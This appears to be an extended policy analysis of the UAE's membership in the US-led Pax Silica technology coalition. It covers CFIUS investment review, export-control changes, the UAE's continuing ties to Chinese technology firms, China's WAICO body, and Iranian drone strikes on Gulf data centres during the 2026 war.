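Suppose one of these funds wants to buy control of an American company that designs data-centre chips. The fund can start with a declaration, a short form to which the committee must respond within 30 days. The committee may then clear the deal or ask for a full notice, which starts a 45-day review. Because a foreign government would control the company, an investigation of up to 45 more days follows unless the committee finds that the deal will not impair national security.

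The committee considers the threat the buyer poses, the vulnerability the American business creates, and the possible consequences of combining the two. It can approve a deal with conditions, such as restricting the fund's access to chip designs. If conditions are not enough and the parties do not abandon the deal, the committee can refer the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide.

Many cases take longer than this timetable implies. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* explains that parties often withdraw a notice as the deadline approaches and then file again, which restarts the timetable. Some practitioners advise clients to allow five or six months. In 2025 investors withdrew 61 of 207 notices and replaced 51 of those 61 with new ones.

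Emirati investors also seem to use the short form less than others do. Between 2023 and 2025 they submitted 15 short-form declarations and 61 full notices, while Japanese investors submitted 45 declarations and 62 notices. Refiled notices inflate both notice counts, and the Emirati funds may have been buying more sensitive companies. But the difference suggests that many Emirati investors expect the committee to want a full notice, so a quicker route would help them.

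### The Known Investor pilot

A fast track exists, but it predates Pax Silica. President Trump called for one in his America First Investment Policy of February 2025. The Treasury announced the Known Investor Program that May and began a pilot in mid-2025 with a small group of investors who file often. Their identities are confidential. An Emirati fund could well be among them, because Emirati investors file often and the Treasury wanted participants from different regions.

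Under the programme, an investor discloses its ownership structure, management, compliance history and investment strategy before it has a deal to propose. When it later files, it can submit less information, and officials should already be familiar with it.

In February 2026 the Treasury published its proposed criteria. According to CSIS, an investor would need, for example, at least three cleared transactions in the past three years and plans to submit another within 12 months. It would also need a clean five-year record with the committee and only limited ties to adversary countries, which include China. Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) notes that the criteria are not formally limited to particular countries.

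Membership of Pax Silica is not among the criteria, so it gives the UAE no legal advantage here. A fund from a country outside the coalition could qualify on its record, and an Abu Dhabi fund could fail to qualify because it has close Chinese partners. That risk gives Emirati funds a stronger reason to reduce their Chinese ties than anything in the Declaration does.

A fund that qualifies would still face the usual review. U.S. Treasury's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* states that neither the programme nor the pilot will change the committee's jurisdiction or statutory process. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) adds that participation is voluntary, does not remove any duty to file, and "would not guarantee a particular outcome".

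According to CSIS, information collected in advance helps officials judge the buyer, but they must still study how sensitive each American company is. The programme would therefore probably save the least time on chip and AI companies, the companies Abu Dhabi is most eager to invest in. CSIS expected the pilot to continue through 2026 and the Treasury to announce the final details later that year.

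Budget disputes in Congress also hindered any fast track. A month after Al Hajeri spoke, funding lapsed at the Department of Homeland Security, a member of the committee, which paused the legal deadlines from 14 February to 30 April. Including two other lapses since October 2025, the deadlines were paused for more than 120 days. An investor whose case was pending through all three lapses would have lost more time than exchanging paperwork in advance could have saved.

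The joint statement did not go as far as Al Hajeri had. In it, Emirati officials only "welcomed the announcement" of the pilot, which the Treasury had announced eight months earlier, and the United States promised them nothing. Al Hajeri may have known of an unpublished understanding, but more likely he was describing what he hoped a trusted partner would receive.

Under American law, investors from "excepted foreign states" who meet further conditions are exempt from the mandatory filing rules and from some of the committee's jurisdiction over smaller investments. According to the U.S. Treasury page, New Zealand and the United Kingdom met the requirements for this status in 2023. Australia and Canada also have it, but the UAE does not. Britain and Australia had it well before they helped found Pax Silica, and Japan and South Korea did not gain it by joining the coalition.

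Membership could help informally, because the State Department sits on the committee and its officials may want a coalition partner's investments to go smoothly. But they have to persuade colleagues from other departments, and Defense in particular has little reason to approve a risky purchase for the sake of Helberg's initiative.

### A legal gain in July 2026

The UAE gained a legal advantage in July 2026, six months after it signed, when the Commerce Department moved it into Country Group A:5, one of the most favourable groups for export controls. Whether an investor must file with CFIUS depends partly on whether it could receive the American company's technology without a licence, so easier exports also mean fewer compulsory filings. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) attributes this effect to two licence exceptions that CFIUS recognises. One covers certain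 technology and software, and the other, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers a wide range of sensitive goods and know-how.

The second exception is more valuable, but few Emirati investors can use it. Commerce approved the UAE's government agencies for it but said the approval does not extend to state-owned corporations. MGX is not on the list of approved entities. Commerce listed G42 and its subsidiary Core42, but only for advanced computing products, and their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department acts. The law firm Skadden expects companies on the list to have fewer mandatory filings. That may make little difference to G42 except when it invests in American makers of AI chips and servers.

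The change also leaves the rule on state ownership in place. An Abu Dhabi state fund that buys a substantial interest in an American AI company must still file with CFIUS, even if it could easily import the company's products. CFIUS can also examine deals that don't require a filing, so a cautious investor may choose to file anyway.

In the Federal Register, the Commerce Department justified the UAE's new status by citing the country's role as a defence partner, its help during the American campaign against Iran, its trade and investment, its own export controls and the technology deal of May 2025. It did not mention Pax Silica. Membership may have made US officials more receptive, but the official reasons would all have applied if the UAE had never signed.

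### Access to technology and a seat at the table

Al Hajeri also said that the UAE would get access, "in a very structured way", to technology that many countries lack. That fairly describes how the UAE gets American chips, with licences, checks on customers and reports to the Commerce Department. This structure came from the bilateral deals of 2025, and the Declaration added only a promise to "endeavor" to provide access.

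The promise also serves American companies. The Carnegie Endowment describes Pax Silica as "the front-end of the effort to promote the American technology stack", partly to contain Chinese technology. On this reading, Washington is almost as eager for signatories to buy American products as they are to get permission to buy them. That should help the UAE, since Washington has less reason to delay sales to a wealthy customer it wants to win. It would help less if American officials began to doubt that the chips were secure in Abu Dhabi.

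Al Hajeri also saw joining as confirmation that the UAE was "a trusted partner". But Trump had recently threatened a 25% tariff on countries that do business with Iran, which include the UAE. Asked about this on the day of the signing, Helberg told Uppal that he was "very confident in the strength and depth" of the relationship, but he did not say that the UAE would be exempt.

A place in the coalition's discussions is harder to value. The UAE had attended the December meeting without signing, and in January the coalition had no budget to divide and no rules to vote on. A place could become more useful once members began choosing projects, because early participants can suggest ports, refineries and data centres in which they have an interest. Al Hajeri seemed to have this in mind when he said that partners were "able to make investments together". The UAE is better placed than most members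 to profit from such talks because it usually brings money to invest, but for the same reason it could have had many of them without joining.

### The South Korean deal

As an example of what would follow, Al Hajeri told The National that the UAE would announce an AI investment deal with South Korea "very soon", and that "then more countries" would become part of its AI investment strategy. South Korea is a founder of Pax Silica and a leading producer of memory chips, so a deal with the UAE would be a natural project for the coalition.

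South Korea and the UAE had agreed on much of the cooperation two months earlier. On 18 November 2025 Presidents Lee Jae-myung and Mohamed bin Zayed met in Abu Dhabi and agreed that Korean companies would take part in Stargate UAE, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Announcement of Korea-UAE Summit Achievements*. The Koreans would help build data centres and a power grid combining nuclear, gas and renewable energy. The two countries also planned to test "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines, in port logistics at Busan and Abu Dhabi's Khalifa Port, and to extend cooperation to the chip supply chain.

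Reports of the summit mention 30 trillion won, or about $20 billion. According to CDO Magazine, this is an estimate of what companies from around the world, not just Korean ones, would initially invest in Stargate UAE. The agreement on AI was one of seven memoranda of understanding from the visit.

The next large announcement came six weeks after Al Hajeri's remark, when Kang Hoon-sik, the Korean president's chief of staff, returned to Seoul from Abu Dhabi on 26 February 2026 and announced joint projects worth more than $65 billion. Kang had travelled there in late February as a special envoy and delivered a letter to Sheikh Mohamed. The UAE Presidency's *UAE President receives written message from President of Republic of Korea* (2026) describes the letter's subject as cooperation under the countries' "Special Strategic Partnership".

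The Asia Business Daily's *Kang Hoonshik* reports that defence projects accounted for over $35 billion of that sum and that the remaining $30 billion was an investment the two sides had pledged earlier. They would now restructure that investment to fit the November summit's priorities of defence, AI, nuclear power and culture. Kang did not say how much would go to AI. The two governments would publish the details in a memorandum at their next summit, and working groups would meet every two weeks until then.

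This may be the deal Al Hajeri had in mind, since it involves Emirati investment and came fairly soon. If so, it redirected an old pledge towards AI and other fields, and Kang identified no new money. War with Iran, which broke out soon after Kang's return, also put the timetable at risk. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, a senior Emirati official, was due to visit Korea in March or April to review progress.

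In June, Kim Woo-chang, the Korean president's secretary for national AI policy, was still speaking of growing cooperation in strategic fields including AI, according to Aletihad's *سكرتير رئيس الجمهورية لشؤون سياسة الذكاء الاصطناعي الوطنية في كوريا* (2026). Pax Silica may give Korea and the UAE another place to meet, but their long partnership predates it. Korean companies built the UAE's only nuclear power plant, at Barakah, and that experience probably matters more to a data-centre project that needs a lot of electricity than the fact that both countries signed Pax Silica.

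### New promises and old ones

Most of what sounded substantial in January 2026 dated from 2025. The $1.4 trillion pledge came in March, and the AI Acceleration Partnership and the five-gigawatt campus followed in May. The Commerce Department approved G42's first chips in November, the same month that South Korea joined the Stargate project. The Treasury was also already running its pilot for frequent investors.

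The UAE's new commitments were its endorsement of the Declaration, a promise to explore projects in fields such as 6G and mineral refining, and talks on coordinating minerals investment in other countries. The talks had a precedent in ADQ's consortium with the American development finance agency, but they could lead to something larger if the governments chose specific mines or refineries. None of the new commitments included a sum of money, a deadline or a named company.

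Restating old deals still had some use. The $1.4 trillion and the campus were promises between two leaders. Repeating them in a joint statement gave officials in both foreign ministries a reason to keep working on them. Emirati officials could also tell their own investors that the relationship with Washington had lasted another year. They conceded little in return, since nothing they signed or jointly announced on those two days required the UAE to give up a Chinese supplier, customer or investment.

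## The UAE's ties to Chinese AI after it signed

When the UAE signed the Declaration, Huawei equipment carried part of the country's mobile traffic, Alibaba rented out servers in Dubai, and Chinese software drove taxis around Abu Dhabi. Since then, neither the Emirati government nor the companies seem to have announced an end to any of this business. The UAE has moved away from China mainly in the data centres that house American chips, where Washington insisted on it. It has also stayed out of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China proposed in 2025 and launched in July 2026.

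### Networks and cloud services

Mobile networks are probably the hardest of these ties to undo. Etisalat (now e&), the larger Emirati operator, chose Huawei as a 5G supplier in 2019, and its rival du has also bought from Huawei. American officials spent years trying to change this, and made the sale of F-35 fighter jets depend partly on Huawei's place in Emirati networks. The UAE suspended the F-35 talks in December 2021, citing the cost and the limits the US wanted on its use of the aircraft, and ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France the same month.

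G42, by contrast, agreed to a similar demand two years later and began removing its Chinese hardware. Replacing equipment in a few data centres is much cheaper than replacing it on thousands of masts. The UAE could also buy fighters elsewhere, but no other supplier could sell G42 large numbers of chips close to Nvidia's best. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered small numbers of its older Ascend AI chips to Gulf buyers, and that the UAE had shown no interest.

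Huawei equipment in a mobile network does not give the company direct access to a data centre. Encryption protects most traffic between users and servers, and the operator of a large site can choose its own cables and switches. But a supplier that maintains the network's software could see who is communicating with whom, or interrupt service in a crisis. This risk matters more to the American forces stationed in the UAE than to a company training a model there, which may be why Washington could license chips for Abu Dhabi while Huawei's equipment remained in use.

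Alibaba's cloud business opened its first data centre in Dubai in 2016 and a second in October 2025, three months before the signing. American rules limit what it can offer there, because a company headquartered in China needs a US licence to install the most advanced chips anywhere. The easier export rules that the UAE won in July 2026 do not help Alibaba.

### Models and robotaxis

Chinese models reach Emirati developers through open weights. Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish many of their models this way, so anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and train them further. In September 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and G42 released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that they built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The model was one of the UAE's showpieces that year, and its release came a year and a half after G42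 said it had sold its Chinese investments.

The university's next version, K2 Think V2, came out in January 2026 and uses a base model that the university trained itself. Pax Silica probably did not prompt this change, because the new base model dates from December 2025 and its developers must have started work on it months earlier. They may have wanted to control the training data and show that they could do without Qwen.

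A downloaded model creates a weaker dependency than a mobile network does. Alibaba cannot switch off a copy of Qwen that runs in Abu Dhabi, and it does not see what people type into it. But users inherit whatever the developer trained into the model, including Chinese censorship of political subjects, and have to wait for the developer to publish the next one. New models may become harder to get, because Beijing is considering restrictions on foreign access to some leading Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. It is hard to know how many Emirati companies run Qwen or DeepSeek, since downloads leave no customs record.

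Chinese AI is more visible on the UAE's roads. WeRide, a company from Guangzhou, and its American partner Uber began commercial rides without a safety driver in Abu Dhabi in November 2025, and Baidu also has a robotaxi service there. The US government has barred Chinese software from new connected cars starting with the 2027 model year because it fears the cars could collect sensitive data or be controlled from abroad. The UAE evidently judges the risk differently, and the Declaration allows it to make that choice.

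### Trade, ports and shareholdings

China's customs service counted about $102 billion of trade with the UAE in 2024. Al Hajeri's figure for UAE trade with the United States that year was a little over a third of that, but it excludes oil, which the Chinese figure includes. Trade figures for 2026 will be a poor guide to Emirati policy because the closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted trade with every partner.

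COSCO, a Chinese state shipping company, opened a container terminal at Khalifa Port in Abu Dhabi in 2018 and runs it under a 35-year concession. In December 2025, Helberg told Politico that the coalition could block China's Belt and Road overseas infrastructure programme by "denying China the ability to buy ports", according to Asia Times. He was talking about future purchases, and nobody seems to have asked the UAE to cancel COSCO's concession.

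The UAE did act on a narrower American worry at the same port in 2021, when it stopped construction at a site where US intelligence agencies suspected China was building a military facility. Anwar Gargash, the Emirati president's diplomatic adviser, confirmed that work had stopped because of the American concerns but denied that the site was military.

Abu Dhabi investors also own shares in Chinese companies. CYVN, an investment company owned by the Abu Dhabi government, put $2.2 billion into the electric carmaker Nio in December 2023, raising its stake to about a fifth. On 22 January 2026, eight days after the signing ceremony, MGX took 15% of the joint venture that now runs TikTok in the United States, with the Trump administration's approval. ByteDance kept 19.9%. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42, which had sold its own ByteDance shares two years earlier while trying to reassure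 Washington.

The UAE has also been a member of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia, since January 2024. In July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a statement that gave the United Nations the central role in AI governance, which is closer to China's position than to the US position. But the group has no common rules on chips or networks. India, another member, joined Pax Silica in February 2026, so American officials evidently do not treat BRICS membership as a bar to joining the coalition.

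### What the Declaration could require of these ties

A strict reading of the clause on undue access would cover much of this business. Mobile networks and ports are critical infrastructure by almost any definition, and a supplier that maintains a network's software has access to the network and some control over it. A government that took the clause seriously might audit Huawei's maintenance work, keep Chinese contractors away from the Abu Dhabi AI campus and refuse COSCO a second terminal.

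But the clause lets each government set its own policies, and the UAE has no general policy against Huawei, so its partners have little to help enforce. The clause would matter more if the UAE adopted a stricter rule and then asked its partners for intelligence about a particular company.

The clause on non-market practices affects trade more than technology. The usual remedy for dumping is an import duty, but the UAE cannot easily impose one alone because its customs union with five other Gulf monarchies handles anti-dumping cases jointly. The UAE also has conflicting interests, since Dubai earns a good deal from re-exporting cheap Chinese goods, while state-owned Emirates Global Aluminium competes with Chinese smelters. Abu Dhabi might not welcome a broad definition of "non-market practices", because American trade lawyers often apply the term to state-owned investors and subsidised energy.

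Nobody seems to have publicly invoked either clause against the UAE. This is only weak evidence that American officials are content with Emirati policy, because chip licences give them a better way to put pressure on the UAE. They could use the licences to press it over Huawei's role in its mobile networks. They have so far chosen not to, which suggests that they consider Huawei's role less important than the security of the data centres.

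### WAICO

Li Qiang, the Chinese premier, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO will be based in Shanghai, and its stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

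WAICO has a firmer legal basis than Pax Silica. Its founding agreement is a treaty, which China's legislature ratified in November, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), an account of a Chinese foreign ministry briefing. WAICO will also have a council to make decisions and a secretariat to carry them out, while Pax Silica has neither.

WAICO's programme is modest by comparison. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists three priorities for WAICO in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: training and joint research, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work on AI. None of these requires a member to buy Chinese equipment or restrict American companies. SESEC leaves open whether members will keep real freedom of choice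 or end up adopting Chinese-led standards.

Scholars in China also disagree about this. Shinan Hao of Shanghai International Studies University expects developing countries' economic and technological links with China to deepen as they adopt its models, infrastructure and technical standards. He compares this to the Belt and Road in *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*, a report by the news site Eco-Business. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University told the same outlet that seeing the training as a way of imposing Chinese values was "a far-fetched fantasy". Hao's argument doesn't depend on China intending to impose its values, since engineers who learn on Chinese tools will tend to keep using them. It applies less to the UAE, which has its own AI university and plenty of American suppliers.

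The UAE is not among the 37 members that SESEC listed in early August. Oman is the only Gulf monarchy on the list. *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body* (Ameerudheen, 2026) reports that Ali Amer Al Shidhani, an under-secretary at Oman's communications ministry, signed for the country at the founding ceremony. A second group signed on 31 July, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam among them.

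By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, one more than SESEC lists. The extra member could be Turkmenistan, which some reports already count as a founder but SESEC does not. An Emirati accession would almost certainly have made news, because Washington was watching closely.

The UAE's absence stands out most among its BRICS partners. Of the ten countries that were full BRICS members in 2025, all but the UAE, India and Egypt are on SESEC's list. Of the ten, only India and the UAE have signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Egypt has joined neither group, so countries may have other reasons for avoiding WAICO, but joining Pax Silica is a likely reason in the UAE's case. Iran's membership of WAICO may be another, after the fighting of 2026.

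The closest thing to an Emirati response came from academics. On the day of the signing, Xinhua's Arabic service published a report from Abu Dhabi in which three scholars at Emirati universities welcomed WAICO. Khaled Shuaib of the United Arab Emirates University said that universities would be among its main beneficiaries, and that taking part in international initiatives would give Emirati researchers more opportunities. All three scholars work at federal institutions and would be unlikely to have welcomed WAICO if the government had been openly hostile to it. But Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, chose them, and they did not speak for the government or call on it to join.

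The Emirati government does not seem to have said whether China invited it or how it would reply. It has an easy way to take part in WAICO without joining, because the council may grant observer status to any state. As an observer, the UAE could attend meetings and let its universities join projects while truthfully telling Washington that it was not a member.

### Singapore and Kazakhstan

Lists of countries in both groupings often include Singapore, wrongly or at least prematurely. In a parliamentary reply on 9 September, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), said that the government had been invited to join WAICO and would consider the invitation alongside its other dealings with China. SESEC does not list Singapore as a member either.

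The ministry's answer also shows how a small state can defend ties to both sides. It said that Singapore takes part in initiatives according to their aims and its own interests, and that it was "less meaningful to make one-to-one comparisons" between them. It mentioned a cyber dialogue with the United States and a digital policy dialogue with China. In its December 2025 statement on the first summit, the ministry had stressed that the Declaration was "non-binding". If Singapore accepts the invitation, it will presumably argue, correctly, that it made no promise to stay away from other groups.

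Kazakhstan has already tried dual membership, signing the Declaration on 25 June 2026 and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. During President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev's visit to Shanghai that July, Kazakh and Chinese companies signed more than 70 agreements with a stated value of over $15 billion, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026). Some involved Huawei, and others involved a planned data-centre complex at Ekibastuz with a capacity of up to one gigawatt, the same as Stargate UAE.

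This alarmed US officials. On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, a declaration of shared aims that the United States had promoted in June. A US official told Reuters that countries could not "have it both ways". The draft described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

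The UAE had joined the June statement, as the Emirati news site 24.ae reported, so it would presumably receive the letter. It is not in WAICO, so it would have nothing to renounce. The wording could still cause it trouble, because the officials did not name WAICO and "duplicative initiatives" might cover other initiatives. BRICS has a statement on AI but no AI organisation, so including it would be a stretch, and India would also object. Commercial contracts with Huawei or Alibaba are not initiatives.

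The letter also marks a change of tone from January, when Helberg rejected a purity test for partners that did business with both Washington and Beijing. By August his department was preparing to apply such a test, though only to membership of organisations. The department may have judged that a rival body with a treaty and a Chinese headquarters posed a different problem from a partner's old contracts.

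Reuters could not determine when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the text first. In September, The Times of Central Asia found no public evidence that Kazakhstan had received such a demand. Tokayev told Xinhua that AI should not become a new instrument of geopolitical confrontation and that his country's approach to the issue was aligned with Beijing's. He announced no plan to leave Pax Silica.

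Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist, thinks American pressure on Kazakhstan would fail, and that much depends on whether Washington makes alignment a condition of further partnership. In *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026), also in The Times of Central Asia, he pointed to agreements on mineral deposits that the United States wants. The Turkish think tank ANKASAM is less confident, arguing that as these technologies become more sensitive, each power may treat cooperation with the other as a risk, which would undermine Kazakhstan's practice of working with everyone.

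The Kazakh case shows that a government can belong to both groupings for at least some months without a visible penalty. The UAE would take a bigger risk by doing the same. Kazakhstan offers ore that American buyers want, and it had received few advanced chips, so Washington had little chip supply to withhold. The UAE depends on American chips for a five-gigawatt campus, and its favourable status rests on a rule that the Commerce Department can change. WAICO would have to offer a great deal to justify that risk, and the UAE can mostly get training courses and open models without joining.

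### Beijing's response

China's public response to Pax Silica has been restrained. After the report of the draft letter, its embassy in Washington said it opposed politicising trade and technology, which "will only stifle global AI advances". The embassy did not threaten countries that had signed the Declaration. Beijing does not seem to have punished the UAE for signing, although it has shown elsewhere that it can use trade and minerals to punish countries.

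Restraint serves China's interests because the UAE is a large market and a gateway to others, and punishing it would support the American claim that dependence on China is dangerous. Beijing also has less reason to retaliate because Huawei and COSCO have kept their Emirati business since the UAE signed the Declaration. China might respond more harshly if the UAE began to exclude Chinese companies from its networks and ports.

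China has worked harder to offer an alternative. President Xi Jinping used the launch of WAICO to promote Chinese open-weight models to countries that cannot afford or easily obtain the leading American ones. Mchunu reports that in November Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, invited more countries to join and spoke of sharing the benefits of AI with the Global South. Xue said he was sure that China would welcome American participation in its training work. China's alternative would lose much of its appeal if Beijing went ahead with restrictions on its best models. It has also always been weaker on hardware, which the UAE needs most.

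### Alignment, hedging or bargaining

Two years before Pax Silica existed, Peng Xiao of G42 said that his company could not work with both the American and Chinese sides. His statement remains the clearest case that the UAE has to choose the American one. Helberg speaks of the whole country in similar terms. The evidence for this view is strongest in computing, where G42 largely met Washington's demands. The UAE has also stayed out of WAICO, and in November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology.

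But Xiao's argument was about a company that needed Nvidia's chips, and it does not apply to an operator that is satisfied with its Huawei masts. Helberg has an interest in presenting his newest partners as committed. There is little sign that the UAE has begun to limit Chinese suppliers in sectors where Washington had not made this a condition, as it should have by now if it had sided with the US across the whole supply chain.

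Hedging means keeping good relations with both the US and China in case one of them proves unreliable. Gargash gave the classic statement of this view at a conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2022, when he said that the UAE had no interest in choosing sides between great powers, and that its trade was increasingly with the East while its main security and investment ties were in the West. On this view, the UAE signed the Declaration because doing so committed it to little. The Elcano Royal Institute's description of the text as mainly a signal fits this well, as does the UAE's continued business with Huawei, Alibaba and COSCO.

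The UAE's absence from WAICO fits this interpretation poorly. Joining would have been an obvious hedge, and Kazakhstan and Oman both joined. The UAE's absence suggests that it either expected a serious American reaction or saw too little benefit in joining to risk even a mild one. Gargash was also speaking before the United States restricted chip sales to the Gulf, when the UAE had much less to lose by staying neutral.

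A third view is that the UAE uses its position to get better terms. Brad Smith of Microsoft warned that governments short of American chips may turn to China. If he is right, a government that can credibly threaten to do so should get more from Washington. Hao thinks Southeast Asian countries can similarly benefit from competition between the two blocs and avoid relying on only one. His reasoning could apply to any country that both powers want to win over, including the UAE.

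Nofar Ramoul (2026), a columnist for the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, argues that the UAE's investments and worldwide network of ports give it a chance to help write the coalition's rules. Ramoul cites the $600 million that the state fund ADQ put into the minerals consortium of October 2025. Governments still have to define which technologies deserve protection and on what conditions equipment, knowledge and capital can move. The column does not discuss the UAE's ties to China, but these decisions will affect those ties. Emirati negotiators could, for example, argue for a definition of sensitive infrastructure that covers data centres but leaves out existing mobile networks.

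The UAE has clearly bargained with Washington, offering investment in return for easier access to chips. There is much less evidence that it has bargained with Beijing, or that it won American concessions by threatening to buy Chinese chips. Huawei had few chips to sell, and American officials knew it. Emirati money and energy, and American companies' eagerness to use them, explain the concessions better.

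The three views overlap, since a government can bargain with one power while hedging against it. But they lead to different expectations about what the UAE will do when the two powers make incompatible demands.

| What to look for | What it would suggest | Record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| e& and du replace Huawei equipment without an American ultimatum | Alignment | No announced plan |
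| The UAE joins WAICO or becomes an observer | Hedging | Not on SESEC's list of members; no known request for observer status |
| Emirati companies buy Huawei AI chips in quantity | Hedging, or bargaining if Washington then improves its offer | No known large order |
| Abu Dhabi funds sell their remaining Chinese technology shares | Alignment | G42 sold in 2024; other funds kept some holdings |
| Beijing offers the UAE special terms and Washington responds | Bargaining with both | No public example |
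| Emirati developers drop Chinese base models | Alignment, or a wish for independence from both | K2 Think did so in January 2026 |

The UAE appears to have aligned with the United States in computing and hedged almost everywhere else. It has mostly accepted American conditions when the United States controlled something it could not buy elsewhere, and kept its Chinese suppliers when it had other options. The main exception is WAICO, which the UAE stayed away from without any public American demand. It may have done so to protect its export licences, since Emirati officials could guess how the Commerce Department would react.

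The UAE has had to give up little under this arrangement because the United States has asked for little outside the data centres. G42's approval for advanced chips comes up for renewal in April 2027, which gives American officials an opportunity to ask for more. If they made the renewal depend on removing Huawei from the mobile networks, the UAE would have to weigh the cost of new masts and Beijing's anger against access to chips for its campus. In 2021 it kept Huawei and bought French fighter jets, but France has no equivalent of Nvidia to supply the chips.

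## The war with Iran and the safety of Gulf data centres

On 28 February 2026, six weeks after the signing in Abu Dhabi, the United States and Israel began an air war against Iran. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states that host them, and closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. On the second day, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the UAE. A ceasefire lasted from 8 April to 8 July, with many violations. Fighting then resumed at a lower intensity, and in mid-July the US Navy reimposed a blockade of Iranian ports.

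The war was still going on in November. On the 13th, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted an American radar in Bahrain, their first claimed attack on US military assets in a Gulf country since early September (Reuters, *Iran's Guards say they targeted a US early-warning radar in Bahrain*, 2026). More attacks followed on the 15th and 17th, and Bahrain said it had intercepted them. Abdallah and Choukeir's *Iran attacks US military radar system in Bahrain with drones* (2026) reported no casualties or damage on the 17th and described the war as a stalemate.

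### The strikes on Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud company, divides its UAE region into three "availability zones". Each is a group of data centres with its own power supply, far enough from the others that a fire in one zone should not stop the rest. At about 4.30 pm local time on 1 March, "objects" struck a data centre in one zone, "creating sparks and fire", according to the AWS notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Customers reported outages in a second zone, and about 60 AWS services went down.

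AWS did not mention Iran at first, but a day and a half later it said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had come down close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it (w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*). The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from the firefighting caused more damage. According to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, Reuters called the UAE strike the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data centre.

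The failures affected banking, payments, ride-hailing, food delivery and business software, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that such services were disrupted for more than 24 hours. The data centres took far longer to repair. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March, and in April the region lost a second zone and went completely offline. The Guards claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles (TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026)). AWS does not seem to have confirmed this, and the region had already been down for three months.

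On 15 September AWS said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS was still repairing the other two UAE zones and promised news on restoring services there "in the coming months". For Bahrain it promised only an update in early 2027.

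### Threats to other sites

Iran also published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel, including facilities of Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. On 3 April a Guards general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, released a video with satellite images of Stargate UAE and threatened to strike the campus if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants, as President Trump had threatened. Nobody seems to have reported a hit on the campus. In Dubai, shrapnel from an interception slightly damaged an Oracle building.

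In October Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, extended the threat to cables as well as data centres and AI facilities across the region, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026). The undersea cables that connect the Gulf to Africa and Asia pass through the Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea, where repair ships cannot easily work during a war. AWS attributed its outages to damaged buildings and lost power. A cut cable usually affects customers less than such damage, because traffic can often take another route and the data survives.

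### Energy, shipping and helium

About a fifth of the world's oil and gas trade normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz. When Iran closed it, the UAE and three of its neighbours together lost about 6.7 million barrels a day of export capacity, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. Brent crude rose from about $72 a barrel to a peak of nearly $120, The Next Web reported. The UAE has a pipeline to Fujairah, a port outside the strait, so it could still sell some oil at the higher price. But Goldman Sachs projected that a long war could shrink the Emirati economy by about 5%, which would leave less money for data centres at home and in the United States.

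The effect on Emirati electricity is less clear. The Next Web argues that cheap power is no longer guaranteed in the Gulf, and cites a 30% rise in gas prices for UAE consumers in April. That figure probably refers to petrol, which would make it weak evidence about electricity. The larger danger to Abu Dhabi's power supply may be a loss of gas from Qatar. Many Emirati power stations burn gas, and some of it comes through an undersea pipeline from Ras Laffan, the Qatari industrial city where Iranian strikes halted production of liquefied natural gas.

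Qatar also produces a third of the world's helium at Ras Laffan. Producers separate helium from natural gas, so a plant that stops processing gas also stops making helium. Chip factories have no good substitute for helium in some steps. Buyers cannot store it for long because liquid helium slowly boils away, even in insulated containers. A ship that waits outside the strait for weeks loses part of its cargo.

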